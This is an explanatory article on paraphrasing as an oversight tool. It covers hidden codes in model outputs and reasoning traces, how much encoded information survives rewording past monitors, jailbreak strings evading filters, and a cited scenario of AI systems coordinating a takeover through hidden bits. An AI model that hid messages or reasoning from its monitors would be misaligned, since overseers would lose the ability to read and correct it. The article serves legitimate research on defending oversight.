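# Paraphrasing in AI oversight: when rewording text helps overseers and when it helps attackers

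## What a paraphraser does and where it can sit in an oversight pipeline

A paraphraser is a program that rewords text while trying to keep its meaning. Most paraphrasers are now language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and anyone can instruct one to rephrase a paragraph. People use them to disguise the origin of AI-written text. Overseers, who check an AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs and training data, use them too. Their checks, some of them automatic, make up the oversight pipeline. Rewording scrambles any information carried by the choice of words, regardless of who put it there or who wants to read it. Anyone deciding whether to install a paraphraser therefore has to work out whether this does more harm to the side hiding something or the side trying to find it.

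### Light, heavy and unfaithful rewording

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as a paraphrase. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) identifies 25 tasks that are called paraphrasing. The common definition asks for the same meaning in different wording, but some of these tasks require exact equivalence and others allow small changes in meaning. One of the paper's examples adapts a rice price for European readers by changing a pound to half a kilo and a dollar to one euro fifty. That change is harmless in a shopping guide but might do harm in a loan file.

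| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | The applicant is self-employed and has annual expenses of $18,742. |
| Light | The applicant is self-employed, with yearly expenses of $18,742. |
| Heavy | Spending comes to $18,742 a year for this borrower, who works independently. |
| Unfaithful | This borrower works independently and has monthly expenditures of $18,742. |

These sentences are made up, but the error in the last one comes from a real experiment. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) studied steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. They told a language model to reword loan summaries aggressively, and in one summary it changed annual expenses of exactly that sum to monthly expenditures, overstating them twelvefold. Given a milder instruction, the same model left the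 line unchanged. The faulty version reads well, so someone without the original has no reason to suspect it.

A paraphraser can reword a text heavily and still be entirely faithful to it, though each phrase it replaces is another chance for error. DIPPER, the paraphraser Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, has one setting for how many words to change and another for how much to reorder. Both run from 0 to 100, and a word setting of 20 changes roughly a fifth of the words. Neither setting controls the number of errors. A missing phrase isn't necessarily an error, since the catalogue of paraphrase types in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) includes additions and deletions alongside word substitutions and changes of spelling, punctuation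 and inflection.

### Wording signals and content signals

A text carries information both in what it says (the content signal) and in how it says it (the wording signal). A faithful paraphrase keeps the content signal and, if it rewords the text heavily enough, replaces the wording signal.

The loan summaries of Anwar and colleagues contain both kinds of signal, in wording and in content. The researchers trained a model to hide an applicant's nationality in the summary using a secret code. Under one code, summaries for English applicants always used the word "employment" and those for Welsh applicants always used "job", a wording signal that a synonym destroys. Under another, the model interpreted the same education and occupation favourably for English applicants and unfavourably for Welsh ones. Rewording an unfavourable judgement leaves it unfavourable, and of the six codes the team planted,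 those in the content survived rewording almost intact.

Wording signals divide further into format and phrasing. Format covers spacing, invisible characters, look-alike letters (a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a") and list style. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) gives the example of a model that stores one bit, a single yes or no, by choosing bullets over numbers and then uses it later in its reasoning. Phrasing covers word choice ("big" or "large", "don't" or "do not") and grammar (active or passive voice).

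An overseer can often repair format without a paraphraser. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, inserted invisible characters into documents and then ran a simple cleaning program, which restored 97% of them exactly. The same program restored none of the documents in which words had been replaced with synonyms, because the altered text doesn't show what the original words were.

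A fixed set of rules may be enough to scramble a signal hidden in phrasing. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a program that replaces every word in a set of synonyms with one standard choice. A receiver trying to read bits hidden in the synonyms was then right 51.6% of the time, which is about chance. However, the program scrambles only the choices on its lists. A language model rewrites everything, including habits of phrasing that nobody thought to list, but the overseer has to accept the occasional monthly expenditure.

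*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) states the limit of all this formally. Write Z for the text, M for its meaning, Π(Z) for the reworded text, Y for whatever a reader hopes to infer and X for what the reader already knows. The expression I(Y; Z | X) stands for the information that Z adds about Y for a reader who knows X. If the paraphraser works from the meaning alone, then

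I(Y; Π(Z) | X) ≤ I(Y; M | X) ≤ I(Y; Z | X).

Reworded text can carry no more information about Y than the meaning does, and the meaning can carry no more than the original text. Rewording removes the difference between what the original and reworded texts carry. The information that survives is at most H(M | X), the reader's uncertainty about what the text will mean. A sender therefore has much more room to hide information in the meaning of a free-form essay than in that of a one-word verdict.

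The condition "from the meaning alone" idealizes the paraphraser. Real paraphrasers take the original text as input, and a light one copies many of its words. Some wording signals that the inequality rules out therefore survive.

### Where the signals come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The bank approved the", it might give "loan" 60%, "application" 25% and "request" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. Krishna and colleagues generated texts from two of their models by sampling only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.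 Hundreds of such choices leave a statistical pattern in the finished text, because a model picks likely words more consistently than a person does. A watermark is a pattern of this kind that someone adds on purpose, by adjusting the probabilities so that certain words appear more often. A paraphraser makes all the choices again with its own probabilities, so its output has the paraphraser's statistical pattern.

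Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. It adjusts the numbers inside the model until the tokens in those examples become more probable. Often another model wrote the examples, and the practice is then called distillation, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as training a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers use distillation widely, including to pass reasoning ability on to smaller models. But the student learns to reproduce the teacher's tokens, which carry its wording as well as its facts. This can lead to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that appear unrelated to them. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the best-known demonstration in *You Didn't Have to Say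 It like That*. Researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers chose the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to the trait.

### Four places where rewording happens

How useful a paraphraser is to an overseer depends on who runs it and who last changes the text before it takes effect. The side that changes the text last can respond to what the other side has done.

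A writer can paraphrase a text before it reaches a watermark check or a detector, which is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. The writer moves last, because the overseer has already chosen the check and can only score what arrives. A student handing in a machine-written essay, for example, wants to keep the argument but remove the statistical pattern the overseer needs. If the essay came from a watermarked model, the student needs a second model to paraphrase it because, as Krishna and colleagues point out, the first model's paraphrase would also be watermarked. They also proposed that the company behind the model store everything it generates and search the store for text with a similar meaning. Keeping the argument makes the student's paraphrase easier to find this way. An overseer could also paraphrase submissions before scoring them, but this made detection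 worse when Shill and Nandi tried it.

With prompts, the order reverses, and the overseer can move last by placing a paraphraser between the user and the model or in front of a safety filter. Some attacks on language models depend on an exact string of words that gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. The overseer wants to break that string but preserve the request, so that honest users still get their answers. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, will try to put the attack into the meaning of the request, which a faithful paraphraser preserves. Attackers can also reword text themselves. Gohsen and colleagues describe a program that sorts sentences by sentiment. It correctly labelled "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as negative, but labelled it positive when the two halves of the sentence were swapped. A safety filter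 that sorts prompts by their wording can fail in the same way.

A third place for a paraphraser is between a model's output and a training set. Before fine-tuning a student model on a teacher model's text, a developer can paraphrase the text to keep the facts and worked solutions but destroy any hidden trait. Because this is the last change before training, the student learns from the paraphraser's own wording, which can introduce a trait. Gisler and colleagues told one copy of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved dolphins and had it faithfully reword a thousand sentences about topics such as microscopes. Another copy, fine-tuned on the results, named the dolphin as its favourite animal about 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral paraphraser's rewordings. This gives developers good reason to check where a paraphraser came from, although the effect was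 strong for only two of the five animals tested, the paraphraser and student were the same model, and evidence for transfer between different models is mixed.

Sometimes the training set belongs to the adversary, as when a company suspects that rivals are distilling its model without permission. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the company can reword its model's reasoning before release so that copies learn less from it or inherit a watermark. The copier can then reword the text again. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), this second rewording did not reduce the copy's ability. Student models scored above 77% on average on a set of school mathematics problems, against 68 to 69% for the unmodified control.

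The last place a paraphraser can sit is on the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A monitor, either a person or another model, reads the trace for signs of misbehaviour. The trace is useful because it exposes reasoning before the model acts, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) observes, but it may contain encoded reasoning that the model can use and an ordinary reader cannot see. The overseer runs the paraphraser to break any such code while keeping the steps of the argument, whereas a model that relies on a code gains only if the code survives.

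The effect of paraphrasing depends heavily on whether the reworded trace goes only to the monitor or also back to the model. If only the monitor receives it, the model has already worked from the original and could use any code hidden in its wording. The monitor may get a plainer text, or may lose the odd phrasing that would have raised suspicion. If the model continues from the reworded trace, paraphrasing removes the code before the model can use it, but the model can start a new code in the next step it writes.

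Giving a model a paraphrase of its own reasoning can make it less accurate, even when the reasoning hides nothing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) replaced models' reasoning partway through with a paraphrase and had the same models continue, and accuracy fell. The paraphrases had fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". These look like filler, but the researchers found that they help a model catch its own mistakes. A paraphraser can also add doubt. In one trace that Roger prints, from an experiment on training data, the model correctly works out that csc 330° is −2 and stops to double-check. The paraphrase has "This is wrong" at that point, so a monitor with only the paraphrase would see a mistake that the model never made.

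### Putting numbers on detection

We need a few standard measures to compare whether overseers or attackers gain from paraphrasing at the detector. We can illustrate these measures with a few invented scores, where a higher score means the detector rates the text as more machine-like.

| Texts | Detector scores |
| --- | --- |
| Human | 10, 20, 30, 40, 80 |
| Machine | 15, 50, 60, 70, 90 |
| Machine, reworded | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 |

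AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text above a randomly chosen human text; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Five human and five unaltered machine texts make 25 human-machine pairs. The machine text has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 18/25, or 0.72.

A school or a newspaper needs a threshold above which it flags a text, and an AUROC doesn't provide one. Flagging everything above 45 catches four of the five machine texts but also wrongly flags the human text that scored 80, so the false-positive rate is one in five, or 20%. Flagging only scores above 80 produces no false positives but catches just one machine text, a detection rate of 20%.

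Rewording raises the AUROC in this example to 20/25, or 0.80, because the machine text that had scored 15 now scores at least 50. But the detector no longer catches anything at the strict threshold. Shill and Nandi found real detectors for which these two measures also moved in opposite directions.

For this reason, Krishna and colleagues recommend fixing the false-positive rate at a low value and reporting how many machine texts the detector still catches. They use 1%, now a common choice, although they think even that is probably too high in practice. At that rate, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would accuse about 100 students. Setting such a threshold requires far more than five human texts. Shill and Nandi took half of their unaltered human documents, set the threshold at the score that 99% of that half fell below, and then measured everything on the other half. The 1%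 rate applies to unaltered human writing, and the detector can wrongly flag a much larger share of drafts that honest writers have run through a paraphraser.

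## Measuring what a paraphraser removes, keeps and damages

A paraphraser can fail an overseer by leaving in signals it should have removed or by damaging content it should have kept. Heavier rewording tends to reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. Both error rates depend on the kind of text, so an overseer has to measure them on the kind of documents the paraphraser will handle.

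### Testing a paraphraser before use

To measure how much hidden information a paraphraser removes, an overseer has to know what was hidden in the text. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, hid random messages in answers to questions, had a paraphraser reword the answers and then tried to read the messages back. Anwar and colleagues later added checks on text with nothing hidden in it. Combining their methods gives a five-step test.

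1. Plant random bits in a large set of texts, using several wording signals and at least one content signal. The bits have to be random so that nobody can guess them from the topic.
2. Read the bits back before any rewording. Anwar and colleagues required their decoder, the model that reads the code, to be right more than 90% of the time at this stage. If the decoder never worked, a low score later on means nothing.
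3. Reword the texts and read the bits again. A determined adversary would retrain the decoder on reworded examples, so the overseer should try that too.
4. Reword a second set of texts, with nothing planted, and compare each one with its original for changed, missing and added facts.
5. Give both versions of the second set to the model or person who will use them, and compare how well they do the task.

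The second set is there because a drop in performance on the first is ambiguous. If a model does worse on reworded text, the paraphraser may have removed a code the model was using or a number it needed. The same ambiguity affects the paraphrase-and-distill test, which trains one copy of a model on original reasoning traces and another on reworded ones.

Small samples can make a paraphraser look safer than it is. If it damages 3% of texts, a sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing no damaged texts. Small leaks are even harder to find, because a decoder that is right 51% of the time on a yes-or-no signal is barely distinguishable from guessing after 10,000 trials.

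### Checking the facts

Numbers are the easiest facts to check. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a program that compares the numbers in a reworded maths problem with those in the original and requests a new paraphrase if they differ. This would detect a missing figure but not the error in the loan summary where annual expenses became monthly ones, because $18,742 is in both versions. If the program recognises only digits, it would also reject an accurate paraphrase with the amounts written out in words.

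It is better to check each number together with what it measures. *PARSE* (2026), a system that cleans documents before an AI agent reads them, extracts numerical and causal facts before rewriting and then verifies that they survived. This is meant to avoid paraphrases like one the paper prints of a company's annual filing. That paraphrase reports "substantial revenue growth" in one division but gives no figure.

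A low error rate per fact can still mean a high error rate per document. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) audited 11 commercial "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI-generated text to make it look human. Each tool altered at least one number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Quotations accounted for much of this, but the range without them was still 11% to 58%. An open model did far better on fact-dense government text, losing at most 2.8% of the numbers and 1.1% of the names, but 6% to 11% of the passages still had a changed number or name. At the 2.8% rate, a loan file with 30 figures has a better than even chance of losing at least one, if errors are independent.

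Besides dropping figures, rewording can change how certain a statement sounds, so that "may cause" becomes "causes". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that on a first rewrite, a small Claude 4.5 model distorted certainty a lot and GPT-5.4 nano only a little. An overseer who counts only figures and names will miss these changes, which could matter a great deal in a medical or scientific document.

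Paraphrasers also add information. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), language models restated accounts written in patients' voices before answering medical questions about them. The models filled gaps with details that clinical case descriptions usually include, and each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point. The restatements also shortened two sets of accounts from an average of 261 words to 174 and from 301 to 167, keeping only 84% and 81% of the facts, compared with 96% for accounts in a less distinctive voice.

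Even so, restating the accounts raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points across 11 models. A twelfth model lost 37.9 points, apparently because its medical fine-tuning left it unable to follow the instruction to rewrite. Overseers therefore learn little from an average over other people's models and should run the last step of the test on the models in their own pipeline.

Comparing thousands of texts by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how small changes to a question affect models' answers, found 94% agreement between people and a model judge on whether an edited question still had the same answer. High agreement is weak evidence that a judge can spot bad edits when nearly all the edits are good. The judge found only five failures among 2,400 edited questions, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with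 it on all but those five.

The remedy is to include paraphrases with known faults, as one part of the *Brittlebench* study did. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that automates this kind of test. It makes some edits that should change a judge's verdict and others, such as a new layout or a faithful paraphrase, that should not. For loan summaries, the overseer could take a few hundred accurate paraphrases, change "annual" to "monthly" in half of them, and count how many of the altered ones the judge catches and how many of the accurate ones it rejects.

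The judge should compare the paraphrase with the original, even when the original is wrong. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's examples, a model working out a card probability multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphraser changed this to 1/208, the correct product, but kept the model's other mistake of putting the chance of drawing a king at 1/52 when the deck has four kings. The correction hides an error that a monitor looking for faulty reasoning needs to see.

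### How much a long text can still carry

The limit on what reworded text can carry comes from a general result, the data-processing inequality. For a planted signal S, with Z again the text and Π(Z) its paraphrase, it gives

I(S; Π(Z)) ≤ I(S; Z),

so rewording can't add information about the signal. This holds only if the paraphraser knows nothing about S except what it gets from Z. A paraphraser with access to the full loan application as well as the summary could put back a detail about the applicant that the summary had left out.

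The inequality also concerns how much information exists, rather than how much a particular reader can use. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a French text, which is useless to someone who reads only English. A translation adds no information, but it lets that reader use what was already there. Rewording can likewise make a hidden signal easier to read.

To see how much of a signal might survive, suppose a writer hides one bit in each choice between "big" and "large". A paraphraser redraws 80% of these choices at random, as if by tossing a coin, and leaves the other 20% alone. Half of the redrawn words come out the same as before by luck, so the paraphraser flips the bit 40% of the time. The most that each choice can reliably carry is then

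1 − H(0.4), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H measures the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a flip has happened. H(0.4) is about 0.971, which leaves 0.029 bits per choice. The paraphraser has removed 97% of the signal, but a text with 1,000 such choices can still carry about 29 bits, enough to pick out one item from a list of 500 million.

Much of the protection here comes from the reader not knowing which words the paraphraser changed. A reader who could identify the 200 untouched choices would recover 200 bits instead of 29. A paraphraser could reveal those choices by copying some phrases whose style is recognisably different from its own.

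When only a small share s of choices survives, each choice carries roughly 0.72 × s² bits. Halving the share from 20% to 10% cuts the total for 1,000 choices from about 29 bits to about 7, but a text four times as long brings it back to 29. A sender who needs to convey only one yes or no can repeat it in every choice and let the receiver take a majority vote. With 100 choices and the original 40% flip rate, the receiver would be right about 98% of the time.

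A long document can therefore leak an attacker's message through a paraphraser, and it can also preserve enough of an overseer's watermark for detection.

Real paraphrasers don't choose between synonyms at random. One that always replaced "large" with "big" would destroy this code, while one that left both words alone would preserve it in a text of any length. So an overseer has to measure the leak rather than calculate it from the share of words that changed.

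### The limit of three bits per kilobyte

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to measure how well paraphrasing removes hidden messages. They worried that a model might hide steps of its reasoning in its wording, but thought the models of the time were unlikely to be doing so. They therefore wrote programs that hid messages in six ways, two adapted from watermarks and four that instructed a model to work the message into its answer. These programs could use secret keys and long calculations that a model would struggle to carry out while writing, so the researchers reasoned that a paraphraser that could stop them could probably stop a model.

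The prompts were 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, reworded them. The researchers wanted a weaker paraphraser because a strong one might read a code hidden in an answer and preserve it.

Before rewording, some of the schemes hid several bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality, but after rewording, almost all the schemes carried fewer than two bits per answer. The paper's headline limit of about three bits per kilobyte (roughly 170 words of English) comes from this result.

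The limit depended on two conditions. The paraphraser had to see the question and keep only what was relevant to answering it, since a paraphraser told to keep everything would also keep an irrelevant remark that held the message. The overseer also had to penalise answers that looked odd, because some messages were made-up acronyms or names. One was the name of an invented town in a short story, which the paraphraser kept because it had no information showing that the name was arbitrary. Even with the penalty, a version of this scheme that screened its own answers for oddness got an average of two bits through.

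An average of two bits can also conceal something worse. Roger and Greenblatt counted a message as received only if every bit arrived, and treated all other messages as completely scrambled. If a message of n bits arrives intact with probability f, their estimate of the capacity is

C = n − H(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1).

Some of the hidden messages were 30 bits long. At that length, an average of two bits per answer means about 8% of the messages arrived whole. An overseer worried about hidden notes building up gradually might accept this, but one guarding a short password should be alarmed that about 8% of answers could deliver it.

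Whether a leak is small enough depends on what someone could do with it. The companion blog post of the same title, *Preventing language models from hiding their reasoning*, considers a model that reads at most 100 kilobytes at once, with two bits hidden in each kilobyte. The resulting 200 bits are too few to explain a complicated way of exploiting software bugs. But a single bit might be enough for AI systems to coordinate a sudden takeover, according to the post.

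Rewording did little harm to the maths answers. As a control, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write its own reasoning to go with GPT-4's final answer. Judges preferred the paraphrases to this reasoning, and the paraphrases kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage, so the paraphraser was doing more than solving the problem again. On the general instructions, however, performance fell by 8%, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred an answer to a reference answer.

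The figure of three bits per kilobyte was measured in 2023 on short answers from particular models, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for other models or other text. Roger and Greenblatt left out schemes that target the paraphraser's weaknesses, because they assumed that an overseer could retrain the paraphraser after seeing the model. They also expected trouble if the model became much more capable than the paraphraser. A weak paraphraser may be unable to determine whether two lines of code can be safely swapped, or to replace an unusual example with an equally good one.

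### Six codes in loan summaries

In the loan experiment of Anwar and colleagues, the model that hid applicants' nationalities in its summaries also had to decide, from a summary alone, whether to accept the applicant. In the invented data, the right decision was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. The applicants' finances indicated the right decision only about 70% of the time, so to do much better the model had to decode the nationality hidden in the summary.

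The team trained a separate version of the model on each of six codes for nationality, two in format, two in phrasing and two in content. On the original summaries, all six versions made the right decision every time. The team then reworded 1,000 new summaries per code and repeated the whole experiment three times.

They tried two instructions for the paraphraser. In the mild one, adapted from an instruction Roger wrote for maths reasoning, they told it to keep the structure, the order and every detail. In the aggressive one, they told it to assume that any feature of the wording might hide a message and to choose its own vocabulary, sentence breaks and formatting. Both required it to preserve the meaning. A model judge then compared 100 originals with their paraphrases for each code and instruction.

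| Signal | Correct decisions, mild | Correct decisions, aggressive | Content kept, mild | Content kept, aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format: capitals in headings | 100% | 61% | 98% | 88% |
| Format: list style | 96% | 74% | 96% | 88% |
| Phrasing: choice of one word | 84% | 38% | 95% | 76% |
| Phrasing: active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 100% | 84% |
| Content: topics and tone | 100% | 95% | 97% | 81% |
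| Content: interpretation of facts | 100% | 100% | 94% | 86% |

The mild paraphraser left five of the six codes largely usable. It destroyed only the grammatical code, which the model could then only guess at. Between 27% and 54% of the pairs of neighbouring words in its output were new, which suggests that it mostly rearranged existing phrases. In the aggressive paraphraser's output, 68% to 84% of the pairs were new.

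The extra rewriting had no effect on one of the content codes and very little on the other. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026), which used four current open-weight models, also found that signals in content survive faithful rewording better than signals in keywords.

The aggressive paraphraser weakened both format codes, but less than one might expect given its explicit instruction to use standard capitalisation. In one published example, the original summary was entirely in lower case and so was the paraphrase. A few lines of ordinary software could have put every heading into the same style and removed that code completely, with no risk to the figures.

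A score of 61% corresponds to a flip rate of 39%, almost the same as in the "big" and "large" example. If the errors are independent and equally common for both nationalities, 1,000 such summaries would still carry about 35 bits. The word-choice code had the lowest score, 38%, but someone who noticed that the model was usually wrong could reverse every decision and be right 62% of the time. On the same assumptions, 1,000 of those summaries would carry about 42 bits, slightly more than with the code that scored 61%. Anwar and colleagues didn't retrain the model on reworded summaries, so an adversary who did might recover more information.

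Paraphrasing also damaged the content of some summaries. According to the judge, the mild paraphraser preserved the content of 97% of summaries overall and the aggressive one only 84%. Besides changing annual expenses to monthly ones, the aggressive paraphraser turned 12 years of self-employment into "a decade and a half" and a full-time job into a permanent one. One applicant spent $71,190 a year on an income of $50,671, but the paraphraser wrote only that their costs exceeded their earnings. Its version of another summary ended in the middle of a section on employment.

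The 84% is only a rough figure, however, because the judge was the same model as the paraphraser and was sometimes too strict. For example, it marked one paraphrase as degraded even though it correctly wrote out every amount in words. The link between rewriting and damage is also weaker than the overall comparison suggests. The aggressive paraphraser introduced the smallest share of new word pairs in the summaries with the topics-and-tone code and a far larger share in those with the fact-interpretation code, yet it damaged more of the topics-and-tone summaries. With 100 comparisons per code, some of that may be chance.

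Anwar and colleagues therefore also measured how the damage affected decisions. They trained another model on uncoded summaries and gave it 2,000 such summaries, first as written and then reworded.

| Summaries | All decisions correct | Correct when the answer was accept | Correct when the answer was reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild rewording | 67% | 69% | 66% |
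| Aggressive rewording | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Aggressive rewording lowered overall accuracy by only three points, which an overseer might well tolerate, but it also shifted the model towards acceptance. The model correctly rejected 59% of the applicants it should have rejected, down from 67%. If half of all applicants deserved a loan, the share accepted would rise from 52% to nearly 58%. The researchers attribute this shift to vague wording, which weakens the bad news in a loan summary because that news is often a precise figure, such as expenses above income. An overseer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the shift, so the last step of the test should report each kind of mistake separately.

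These results show that rewording can fail to remove a code, but not how often it would fail in practice. The team taught the models neat codes, one at a time. A code that a model develops on its own might be messier and easier to break, or might combine several signals. Loan summaries give a writer a lot of freedom to choose what to mention and how to interpret it. A maths solution gives less, although the choice of which method to try first could still carry a message.

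### Choosing how heavily to reword

Heavier rewording is worthwhile if the leaks it prevents would cost more than the errors it adds. In the loan experiment, switching from the mild to the aggressive paraphraser damaged about 13 more summaries in every hundred. If a damaged summary costs $100 to find and correct, the switch adds an average of about $13 per summary, including those with nothing hidden in them.

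The benefit of aggressive rewording depends on which code the overseer expects. It gained nothing against the grammatical code, which mild rewording had already destroyed, and little or nothing against the two content codes. It helped against the format codes, but cleaning software would remove those more safely. There was a real case for it only against the code based on word choice, which was also where it did the most damage. A sensible overseer would begin with cleaning software and mild rewording, and make the rewording heavier only if signals planted in the phrasing still got through. Changing the strength won't help with content codes. To block those, the overseer would have to restrict what the summary can contain, for example by replacing free text with a fixed form.

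A fact check can make heavy rewording much safer. Suppose the aggressive paraphraser damages 16% of summaries, and a judge approves all the sound ones but catches nine in ten of the damaged ones and sends those back for another attempt. If the attempts are independent, fewer than 2% of the summaries that finally pass will be damaged, compared with 3% for the mild paraphraser without a check. The judge must compare only the facts, though, because one that favors wording close to the original would tend to select the paraphrases in which a code had survived.

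Rewording a text twice is less promising. Two mild passes would damage about 6% of summaries if the errors were independent. They would probably also leave the capitals in the headings as they were, because a paraphraser that leaves a feature unchanged the first time is likely to do so again. A second pass makes more sense with a different paraphraser, but the overseer would need to test the two together, because one may drop a figure that the other only rounds slightly.

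## Using an AI-text detector when the text may have been reworded

A detector scores the wording of a text, so paraphrasing can raise or lower the score. In 2023, one pass through a paraphraser could hide nearly all of a model's text from DetectGPT, then among the best detectors. In newer tests on newer detectors, ordinary paraphrasing hid much less machine text but made a good deal of human text look machine-written. Anyone who uses a detector to accuse people should worry at least as much about flagging human text as about missing machine text.

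### How detectors score a text

Most detectors belong to one of two families. Likelihood-based detectors use a language model to calculate how predictable a text is, because machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average surprise per token. For a text of L tokens, where the scoring model gave the token in position i a probability of pᵢ,

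log PPL = −(1/L) Σ log pᵢ.

A text would score 0.69 if every token had a probability of one half, and 2.30 if that probability were one tenth.

This measure fails when a machine text answers a strange prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer scored as more surprising than the average human text under a model that never saw the prompt, because capybaras and black holes rarely appear together.

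Their detector, Binoculars, therefore uses two similar models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under the first model by the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising the second model's predictions are to the first on the same text. Mentioning a capybara makes both numbers large, so the ratio stays small if the writer's choices were about as predictable as a machine's. The capybara text scored 0.73, well below the 0.901 threshold under which Binoculars labels a text machine-written. Shill and Nandi reverse the sign, so a higher score means a more machine-like text. The rest of this section follows their convention.

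DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how far the likelihood of the text drops. The drop tends to be larger for machine-generated text, because the model had already generated likely words. Fast-DetectGPT estimates the same drop in a single run of the scoring model.

Detectors in the other family are models fine-tuned to classify text using labelled examples of human and machine writing. They learn whatever separates the two, which may include style, vocabulary and chance patterns in the training set. One such classifier, RADAR, was trained against a paraphraser that was learning to fool it.

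Replacing words with synonyms affects the two families of detectors differently. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 74% to 30%. Machine text consists mostly of likely words, and a synonym is usually less likely than the word it replaces. The AUROC of two trained classifiers fell by less than 0.03, but they had caught under a quarter of the machine texts before the edit.

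A paraphraser replaces most of the words at once, and the effect on the detector's score depends on which words it chooses. If it favours likely words, it makes any text more predictable, including human text. Telling it to use a richer vocabulary can have the opposite effect. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these human-written essays as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, they flagged 11.6%.

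### DIPPER and the detectors of 2023

To train DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, Krishna and colleagues needed many long passages with the same meaning in different words, which they found in foreign novels with more than one English translation. They matched the translations paragraph by paragraph, shuffled the sentences of one version and taught the model to turn it into the other. After training on 6.3 million such pairs, DIPPER could reword and reorder whole paragraphs. Most earlier paraphrasers had learned from single sentences.

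At a false-positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT detected 70.3% of the texts written by GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The detection rate fell to 28.7% after DIPPER changed about 20% of the words, and to 4.6% at DIPPER's heaviest setting. By an automatic measure, 94% of the heaviest paraphrases were close enough in meaning to the original.

The other results were less dramatic. The detection rate of OpenAI's classifier fell from 21.6% to 14.8%, so it had missed most machine text even before paraphrasing. The rate for RankGen, a model the team repurposed as a detector, rose from 13.5% to 28.5%. At 1% false positives, DetectGPT caught none of the texts by the much stronger GPT-3.5, even before they were reworded. The researchers had to allow 20% false positives to get a detection rate that paraphrasing could lower. Their work established that paraphrasing could defeat a detector, but it also showed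 that the result depended on the detector and on the model that had written the text.

### A limit on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examines how well the best possible detector could do. The answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text. TV compares the probability that a machine would write a given text with the probability that a person would. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the probabilities match for every text and 1 if no text could come from both sources.

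TV is also the largest possible gap between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that fall into any one group. The texts that a detector flags are such a group. At any threshold, therefore, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by TV at most. Averaging that ceiling over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, and remembering that no detector can catch more than 100%, gives

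AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false positive rate, the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of machine texts. To catch 90% at that rate, it would need a TV of at least 0.89.

If a paraphraser brings machine text closer to human text, TV falls, which lowers the limit on how well any detector can perform. But the theorem doesn't imply that paraphrasing has this effect. A paraphraser that leaves recognisable patterns could move machine text further from human text and raise the limit.

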